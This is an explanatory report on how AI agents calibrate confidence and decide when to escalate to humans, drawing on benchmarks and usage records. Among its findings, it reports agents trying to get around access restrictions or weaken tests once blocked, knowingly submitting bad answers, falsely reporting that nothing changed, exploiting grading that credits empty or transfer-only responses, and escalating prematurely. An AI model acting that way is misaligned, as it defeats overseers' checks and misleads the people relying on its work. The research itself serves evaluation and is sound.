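For example, two refund agents each judge 20 claims and get 10 right. Agent C states 90% confidence on ten claims and gets seven of them right, then states 60% on the other ten and gets three right. Agent D states 50% on every claim. Agent C's confidence is too high by 0.2 on the first ten claims and by 0.3 on the other ten, so its ECE is the average, 0.25. Pairing each of its correct answers with each of its wrong ones gives 100 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 49 pairs and equal confidence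 in 42. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21, or 0.70.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent C | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.70 |
| Agent D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Agent C, recalibrated | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

Agent D scores better on both calibration measures, but its confidence doesn't help decide which claims to escalate. If the operator wants half of the claims escalated, Agent C can escalate the ten it gave 60% confidence, leaving three errors among the rest. Agent D has to choose at random, which will leave about five.

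In the last row, the operator replaces Agent C's 90% and 60% with the true success rates, 70% and 30%. The ranking stays the same, but the decisions can change. With a threshold of 80%, the original Agent C settles ten claims itself and gets three wrong, while the recalibrated one escalates all 20. An operator with enough graded cases can recalibrate an agent this way, but recalibration would not help Agent D.

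Real models also show this difference between ranking and calibration. In one set of tests in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked its answers better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.67, but its ECE was twice as large. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example of Agent D. After Gemini 3.8 Flash's judgements of whether its last action had made progress were recalibrated, all its confidence scores fell into a single bin. The ECE was almost zero, although the original scores had ranked those judgements barely better than chance.

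ECE also depends on how many bins the researcher chooses, so ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) preferred the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*. They gave 15 models 200 four-option questions. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

### Inferring a model's threshold from its behaviour

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) used models' decisions to estimate how much confidence they need before they act, which their stated confidence doesn't show. The study gave eight models cases from large records of human decisions: whether a guest kept or cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. An answer was correct if it matched what the people had done, so a correct answer on a loan was one that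 agreed with the lender.

Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a signal, then made a prediction. The signal was a sentence stating what a simple statistical model had found about similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

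DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted each model's escalation rate against predictive accuracy for different groups of cases, fitted a straight line, and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time. They call this accuracy the implicit threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
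| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were always right. Neither model size nor family explains the differences in threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. None of these is a leading model now, and some of the curves were too irregular for a straight line to fit well, so the spread of thresholds is more informative than any single value.

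The prompts in this part of the study did not specify how bad a wrong action is relative to an escalation, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator does have to weigh the two. If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, Chow's rule puts the threshold at 75%, and the closest model's threshold is six percentage points away.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the signal and measuring how often the model still escalated. Suppose that with the signal, a model escalates 60% of cases at 70% accuracy and 30% at 90% accuracy. If it escalates 45% of cases without the signal, halfway between the two, its self-estimated accuracy is taken to be 80%. The method assumes that removing the signal affects escalation only through confidence. But a model might also escalate more because it has less information, which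 would make the estimate of its confidence too low.

By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral was very overconfident but still escalated most of the time, because its threshold was even higher than its self-estimate.

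GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But in one group of loan applications it acted as if it were 38 percentage points less accurate than it was, and in one group of Wikipedia comments it acted as if it were 27 points more accurate. These errors largely cancelled out in the average.

### Telling the model what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move the threshold to 75%. They told the models that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, let them reason longer, or did both. The table shows how often each model's choice to act or escalate matched the cost rule.

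| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning without stated costs made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall. GPT-5-mini did some reasoning even at its lowest setting, which may be why stating the costs was enough to help it. An operator that writes the cost of an error into an agent's instructions should therefore test whether the agent's decisions change.

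Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that read the accuracy from the signal, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. With the original wording of the costs, the trained model made the right choice 100% of the time, including on the film ratings, which it hadn't seen in training.

Without the signal, its score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. Assuming 80% does little harm when the cost ratio is very high or low. At 50:1 the threshold is 98%, so the model escalates, which is nearly always right. At 2:1 the threshold is 50%, so it acts, which is usually right. But at 4:1, a model that assumes 80% will act on every case, including those where its real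 accuracy is 60%. The 84% average includes scores of only 48–68% at that ratio.

So the 100% score shows that a model can learn to apply the cost rule to a number in its prompt, but not that it knows how likely it is to be right. Deployed agents seldom get such a number, but an operator could supply one from its own records, for instance by telling a refund agent that it has decided 92% of missing-parcel claims correctly. That may help more than extra reasoning would. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared agents' predictions of their own scores with their actual scores and found that more information reduced overconfidence, while more reasoning had almost no effect.

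### Predicting success on long tasks

A coding agent may work for hours before anyone finds out whether it succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 hard programming tasks. After each attempt, a separate copy of the same model reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
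| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its confidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by about the same amount on successes and failures, which improved calibration but not ranking. A simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates also left the ranking unchanged, but it reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when the reviewer was asked to look for bugs. Claude's estimates fell twice as far on failures as on successes, which suggests that it found some of the faults, although with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

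Newer models have the same bias. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents could test their work on practice cases, but their scores depended on hidden ones. After each run, the same model read the log and forecast the run's hidden score. All 14 models forecast too high, by 21 points out of 100 on average and by 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. They also gave ranges they expected to contain the score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 55% of the time.

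The agents' main error was underestimating how much worse their work would do on unfamiliar cases. They expected scores to drop 5.5 points from practice to hidden cases, but scores dropped about 18. On two tasks where the hidden cases came from new machines or new regions, they forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. In half of the runs the agent named the risk that its work wouldn't generalise, but its forecasts were as inflated as in the other runs. This is a serious weakness for escalation, because an agent should be most willing to ask for help when a case is unlike those it has tested itself on.

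Cole and colleagues' choice of tasks probably makes overconfidence look worse than it would be in ordinary work, because they rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well, which favours tasks that are harder than they look. But Yang and colleagues also found overconfidence on tasks in a simulated home that ranged from waving to multi-step chores. They tested eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In about half of the runs, the simulator disrupted the task, for example by making the agent drop something. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped the mop it needed and reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

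### Ranking hard tasks and failing attempts

Yang and colleagues' models were much better than Kaddour and colleagues' at ranking tasks by their chance of success, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.87 for forecasts made before starting a task. One likely reason is that the household tasks varied more in difficulty, and predicting that a long chore will go wrong is easier than picking out the failures among 100 similarly hard programming tasks.

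*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) supports this explanation. Hathidara trained a small agent to state its chance of success at every step of a simulated household task, using the eventual outcome as the reward signal. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. A high AUROC may therefore mostly reflect the agent's ability to spot difficult types of case, and a fixed rule such as "escalate all claims over $500" might spot them equally well.

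The timing of the agent's estimate also matters. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the end separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through the AUROC was no higher than 0.60. Agents often dropped one line of search for another, so their earlier confidence was about a path they no longer followed.

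Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence can also fall during a task regardless of whether the agent goes on to succeed. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the drop was about as large on successful attempts as on failed ones. If an operator told such an agent to escalate whenever its confidence fell below 50%, it would escalate more often on longer tasks, and the extra escalations would catch few additional failures. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final estimate and starting again if it is low, but that is too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

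### From confidence to decisions

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract at no cost, or accept it and earn $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. All the models made sensible decisions given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts.

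This seems to conflict with *Act or Escalate?*, which found a wide range of thresholds and very different behavior among models with similar accuracy. But the contracts had explicit payoffs, and Barkan and colleagues accounted for differences in the models' risk aversion. Models probably fall back on their own defaults when they aren't given the payoffs, and overconfidence probably matters more when they are.

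Some models learned from their results. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose even though it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed after the same kind of feedback. These are old models, but the experiment shows that an agent that starts out too bold can improve its decisions just by becoming more cautious overall.

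### Why the same instructions produce different rates

Models given the same instructions will escalate at different rates if their thresholds or confidence levels differ. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) quizzed several models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, but Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9% and Fable 5's averaged 89.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 97.8%, though it was right only 84.3% of the time. If an operator told all three to escalate any answer below 95% confidence, Fable 5 would probably escalate far more often than Sol, even though it made no more errors. Gemini would probably escalate about as rarely as Sol, even though it made five times as many errors.

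An operator that switches models should therefore expect its escalation rate to change even if the cases and instructions stay the same. A lower rate might mean that the new model is more accurate, more overconfident, or more willing to act when unsure. All three would count as progress toward a target of fewer escalations. Running both models on the same graded cases would distinguish these explanations.

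An agent can also meet its target rate while escalating the wrong cases. Suppose an agent with errors like GPT-5-mini's handles 500 loan applications and 500 comments, and 100 of each need a person. It escalates 190 applications and 10 comments. The overall rate is the 20% the operator wanted, but at least 90 of the escalated applications didn't need a person, and at least 90 comments that did need one weren't escalated. If the operator then lowers the target and the agent escalates fewer cases of both types, even more of those comments will go unreviewed. As with the midwives' referrals, the operator can see the problem only by looking at each type of case separately.

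The same applies to groups of people, where low confidence may be deliberate. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider can lower a model's confidence for people it chooses while keeping the predictions accurate. Instead of openly refusing applicants it doesn't want, a lender could then send them into a slow, demanding review on the pretext that the model was unsure. A calibration check can expose this, because the model will be right about those applicants much more often than its confidence implies. The check has to include enough of the people affected, and the auditor has to know that the confidence scores come from the model the lender uses. The paper describes a way for the lender to prove this cryptographically without revealing the model.

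## Benchmarks that test whether agents ask or stop at the right moment

An agent often discovers only partway through a task that it needs a fact or permission from a person. Two benchmarks from 2026 create this situation and record what agents do next. HiL-Bench removes facts from the task, and ImpasseBench breaks the agent's computer environment. Because the researchers planted the problems, they know which escalations were necessary, whereas an operator watching a live agent usually doesn't.

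### Tasks with missing facts

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted 1,131 gaps in 300 existing tasks. Half are coding tasks, and half are questions that the agent answers by querying a database. Each task has three to five gaps. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for northern California schools that names southern ones.

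The researchers rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default. They also checked that models almost never passed a task without help, and that at least one model passed nearly 90% of the time when given all the missing information. Agents can find most of the gaps only after they start work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

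The agent can question a simulated colleague through a tool called ask_human. A language model compares each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the model returns the missing information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A vague question gets no information, and a question that covers several gaps gets an answer to only one.

The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, a measure called pass@3.

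| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Coding, full information | Coding, must ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These models could do most of the work but mostly failed to find out what they needed to know. The test is strict, though, because an agent has to close every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of closing each gap would close all four in a task only about 41% of the time.

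### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues therefore also score the questions themselves. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that those questions resolve. ASK-F1 combines them:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ASK-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of the gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4 in 50, or 8%. Its ASK-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%.

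| | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | ASK-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |

Claude asked about as many questions per task in both domains, but its questions about code were half as likely to be useful, a difference an operator would have missed by counting questions alone.

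The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked anything, and their failures usually came from acting on a wrong belief without noticing a gap. Gemini noticed more gaps in the database tasks but asked about them too broadly. Claude sometimes recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 database-task runs in each condition that ended in "alignment" failures, in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or knowingly gave a bad answer. They found this pattern in nine of the 20 (45%) when Claude had no way to ask, and in eight of the 20 when it had the ask_human tool. This suggests that noticing a problem and escalating it are separate skills, though the sample is small.

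### ASK-F1 as a target

ASK-F1 is a much better target than a count of questions, but the published formula has a loophole. Its precision term counts every question that targets a planted gap, even if the agent has already resolved that gap.

Suppose an agent asks eight questions about a task with five gaps, and four of the questions each resolve a different gap. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 80% and its ASK-F1 is 62%. If it then asks one of the useful questions again in twelve different wordings, 16 of its 20 questions are relevant. Precision and ASK-F1 both rise to 80%, although the agent has learned nothing new and has asked its colleague more than twice as many questions.

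The models in the study don't seem to have benefited from this. Claude asked 4.5 questions per database task at 54.3% precision, or about 2.4 relevant questions, and it resolved about 2.4 gaps. The numbers match about as closely for the other models. Either the models rarely repeated a useful question, or the scoring software already ignores repeats.

Trinh and colleagues did close the loophole in the reward they used for training:

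- +0.3 for a question that targets an unresolved gap
- −0.1 for a question that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved gap
- at the end, the share of the task's gaps that the agent found

The first eight questions in the example would total 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.8, or 1.6. The twelve repeats would then subtract 1.2, leaving 0.4.

The reward also penalizes questions that waste the colleague's time. In a task with five gaps, finding another one adds 0.3, plus 0.2 at the end, while a useless question subtracts 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than a one in six chance of finding a new gap. An operator with busy staff would probably want a higher threshold, and could set one by raising the penalty.

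The researchers used this reward to train Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, on 120 tasks from one domain at a time, then tested it on 30 other tasks in each domain. The scores are in the first version of Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues' paper, *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*.

| ASK-F1 on new tasks | Before training | After training on the other domain | After training on the same domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
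| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Coding | 4% | 12% | 21% |

When the model was trained and tested on the same domain, pass@3 rose from 11% to 24% on database tasks and from 1% to 7% on coding tasks. The reward gave no credit for solving the task, so the model solved more only because it asked better questions. The gains across domains suggest that it learned something general about when to ask. But each domain had only 30 test tasks, so the coding gain amounts to about two tasks. The model also never trained on a task without gaps, so the experiment can't show whether it learned when not to ask.

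### Telling agents to ask

Operators change an agent's instructions more often than its training. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions given to several commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks. In one version, they told the agents that they "MUST ask" or they would fail the task, and forbade them to infer missing details from the existing code.

OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, increased its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7, and its pass@3 rose from 7% to 53%. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, asked only 0.9 more questions on average, and its pass@3 rose from 3% to 12%. A different change that only removed the permission to infer answers from the code helped Claude Code but not Codex.

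This is fairly direct evidence that an operator can change how often an agent escalates by changing its instructions, and that the size of the effect depends on the agent. But every task needed at least three questions, so telling agents to ask more was almost certain to help. The same instruction might produce many needless questions on tasks that leave nothing out.

Agents also ask questions at very different rates to begin with. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and let them decide whether to ask. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. By then, a wrong assumption could already have wasted much of the work.

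### Newer models

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 38.3%, compared with 24% in the paper, and several other old models had also gained more than ten points. The test or its settings have presumably changed, so scores from the leaderboard and the paper aren't directly comparable. Within the leaderboard, the best model solves about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

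Underspecified tasks are still much harder than fully specified ones. Gemini 4 Argon scores 62% on HiL-Bench and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of fully specified coding tasks also run by Scale Labs. The comparison is rough because half of HiL-Bench is database questions.

The leaderboard's scores appear to be pass@3, which does not penalize extra questions, so a developer could raise a model's ranking by making it ask about everything. The new scores therefore show that models get the information they need more often, but not how much of a colleague's time they use to get it.

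### Knowing when to stop

An agent with perfect instructions can still be unable to finish a task. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ImpasseBench by injecting twelve faults into the environments of 102 software repair tasks. The right response depends on the fault.

| Kind of fault | Number | Example | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent barrier | 6 | The agent can't edit the source files | Ask for outside help |
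| Limit on testing | 3 | The agent can't read the test files | Save the repair and report it as untested |
| Temporary fault | 2 | The first two calls to the environment fail | Try again |
| Mismatch | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Check and report it |

For each run with a lasting fault, Chen and colleagues marked the step at which the agent had seen enough evidence to know what was wrong. To know that the source files are off limits, the agent has to see an edit fail and also either see who owns the files or find that it can't change their permissions. To know that a connection is lost for good, it has to see three failures in a row, because in the temporary version of this fault the connection recovers after two.

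Over-persistence, a form of under-escalation, means continuing after there is enough evidence that only outside help can restore progress. Premature handoff, a form of over-escalation, means giving up before that point or failing to retry after a temporary fault. A test that only records whether the agent finished the repair can't distinguish the two.

Chen and colleagues ran eight models with and without an escalation tool, which ends the run and files a ticket for a person. They collected 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps. Without the tool, agents facing permanent barriers had sufficient evidence of them in 98.6% of runs, after seven or eight steps on average. The table shows what the agents did after that point.

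| Permanent barriers | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that exhausted the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an undesired action after it | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The undesired actions were attempts to get around access restrictions or weaken the tests. Every detected attempt came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. The tool prevented most of them, which suggests that agents resort to such actions when they run out of legitimate ways to finish.

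The result also gives some idea of what might happen if an operator set an escalation target of zero. Without the tool, agents could still stop and report an unverified repair, but many kept trying instead. However, the agents with the tool also received instructions to hand off permanent problems, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the instructions.

### Early handoffs and unused tools

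The tool caused few premature handoffs. In ten of the 1,632 runs with a temporary fault, an agent escalated with no repair, although the environment would have recovered. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of the ten, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though the difference could be due to chance. For the other models, the harm was small compared with the large drop in wasted effort. An operator whose faults are nearly all temporary might weigh the two differently.

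How much the tool helped depended on the model. The share of runs in which Kimi K2.5 exhausted its budget fell by 73 percentage points. The two GPT-5.6 models had never exhausted theirs, but they stopped sooner with the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B mostly ignored the tool and filed a ticket in only 19.7% of runs with a permanent barrier. It also seldom exhausted its budget, because it usually declared the task complete and marked the repair as unverified.

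For that model, Chen and colleagues added a rule-based monitor that watched for telltale sequences of errors. When a sequence appeared, the monitor reminded the agent to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed ticket. On 102 new tasks, escalations at permanent barriers rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a script then repaired the environment after each accepted escalation and let the agent continue, the agent solved 21.8% of blocked tasks, up from 7.6%. Its success on tasks without faults hardly changed. A reminder tied to evidence can therefore increase escalation where it is useful, without the operator setting a target rate.

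### What the tickets contained

Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 3,149 tickets from runs with permanent barriers. It judged that 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to act and the rest needed clarification. Nearly all the tickets explained the fault and the help required, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already changed or tested. Someone taking over would have to find the missing details in the agent's log.

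The last column of the table multiplies the first two to give the share of runs that ended with a sufficient ticket.

| Model | Runs with a ticket | Tickets with enough information | Runs with a sufficient ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 92.1% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.8% | 87.4% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | 69.0% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 76.0% | 62% |
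| Kimi K2.5 | 82.0% | 52.7% | 43% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 59.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 49.4% | 72.4% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.7% | 86.9% | 17% |

GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro escalated equally often, but Gemini's tickets were about four times as likely to need clarification. Terra was also the judge. It wasn't told which model had written each ticket, but it may still have rated its own style more highly, so its first place deserves some caution.

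### Credit for doing nothing

Customer service benchmarks can give an agent credit for escalating or refusing when it has done no useful work. The best known is τ-bench, which the customer service company Sierra launched in 2024. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and the benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state. In some tasks the agent should refuse, such as when a customer asks for a ticket change that the airline's policy forbids. An agent that does nothing can get credit for these tasks because it leaves the database in the same state as a correct refusal.

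Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Doing nothing passes a smaller share of the retail tasks, 5 of 115 according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026).

Transferring the customer to a human employee also ensured that the conversation was graded. τ-bench grades a conversation only after it formally ends, which happens when the agent makes such a transfer or the simulated customer sends a closing signal. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a general-purpose agent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking. The agent usually left after its last message, so the customer never sent the signal and the leaderboard recorded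 a failure without checking the work. If the agent had transferred the customer first, the conversation was graded.

As a result, only 51% of the general agent's conversations were graded, compared with 98% for an agent designed for the benchmark. When Liu graded the rest by the same rules, the general agent's accuracy on tasks involving the database rose from 30% to 43%, closing a 13-point gap between the two agents. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, but in 23 of the ungraded conversations the agent had made a required change and received no credit.

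On τ-bench, an agent that immediately transferred every customer would be graded on every task, and would pass those that required no database change and no specific answer. An operator that chose an agent by its τ-bench score could therefore end up with one that transfers too readily. A simple precaution would be to publish the score of an agent that transfers everyone, so that buyers could see how much better a real agent does.

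This kind of grading can also mislead researchers. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a trained controller that chose between handing off and other actions on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It handed off at all 6,771 decision points because the researchers had cut conversations short, and only a handoff could still end them in a way the benchmark would score. The behaviour looked like the collapse into constant abstention seen in some training experiments, but the researchers concluded that they could learn nothing about the controller's judgement from the result.

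### How later versions changed the grading

In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, an agent helps a customer with a faulty phone. According to *Tau3 Bench*, a walkthrough of the code, some of the faults have no fix. In those tasks, the agent is expected to transfer the customer, and the benchmark checks that it did. An agent fails these tasks if it does nothing, and it fails the fixable ones if it transfers the customer instead of repairing the phone.

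The airline and retail tasks have had more general repairs. *SABER* (2025) introduced τ-Bench Verified, which corrected contradictory booking policies and incomplete requests, such as one from a customer who wants to pay "with the credit card" but has several on file. In 2026, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added fixes from outside audits, including corrected expected actions and stricter criteria. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks and drops those with wrong answer keys, unclear descriptions or impossible requests.

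These repairs make the answers more accurate, but an agent may still get credit for doing nothing. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that refusal is still the correct response in many τ²-bench tasks. To distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence, a grader would have to check whether the agent looked up the booking and gave the customer the right reason.

Corrections also make old and new scores hard to compare. Liu found that one release changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When applied to 800 old conversations, the new criteria reversed 77 verdicts, some in each direction, and changed models' scores by −7 to +2.5 percentage points. If an operator requires a minimum score, an update to the grader could change whether its agent passes.

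### From planted problems to real work

The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench knows every answer, replies immediately and has no other work. Real employees make mistakes and have other work waiting, so asking is less valuable in practice than in the benchmark. The tasks are also designed so that an agent can't guess the missing information. In ordinary work, a developer can often choose a sensible default and mention it afterwards, so an agent that always stopped to ask would be annoying.

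ImpasseBench includes tasks without faults and faults that clear up by themselves, so it tests restraint as well as willingness to escalate. But nobody answered the tickets in the main experiment, and the script always restored the environment in the monitor experiment, so neither shows whether an employee would fix the problem correctly, or how soon. None of these benchmarks gave an agent a target for its escalation rate, although the "MUST ask" instruction comes closest.

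The most important difference between these benchmarks and deployment is probably how often the agent needs a person. Suppose an agent notices a gap and asks about it in 60% of incomplete tasks, and asks a needless question in 20% of complete ones. If all its tasks are incomplete, it asks only in tasks that need a question. If only 100 of 1,000 tasks are incomplete, it asks in 60 of those and in 180 of the 900 complete ones, so three quarters of the tasks in which it asks needed no question.

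## Usage records and approval tests from coding agents

Usage records contain the real mix of tasks that benchmarks lack, but nobody has labeled which tasks needed a person. The fullest published records come from coding agents, whose makers can count approvals, refusals and interruptions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also published tests of automated reviewers that answer most approval prompts for the user.

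### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without prompts, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

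Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic attributes the increase to users switching from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who distrusted the agent may also have given it up long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody had changed their habits.

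The agent also stops on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or seek approval for an action (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In some of those cases the agent should presumably have asked first, but the records don't show which ones.

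Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models and the product were improving over those months, and better work needs less correction, so the fall in interventions may be a result of the success rather than its cause. The figures therefore may not support a target of fewer interventions. Anthropic also relied on Claude to classify which sessions had succeeded.

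### Frequent stops and well-timed stops

Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it acts, can also affect how often it stops. ImpasseBench marked the step at which each agent had seen enough evidence to stop, but usage records do not identify that step.

An escalation rate alone can't distinguish good judgement from bad, as with the two agents that escalated 10% of their cases. It is a good sign when an agent asks more often on harder tasks, but the increase could still be too small or too large.

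People may also be less available when an agent has the most to ask. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because some actions classified as having human involvement had none.

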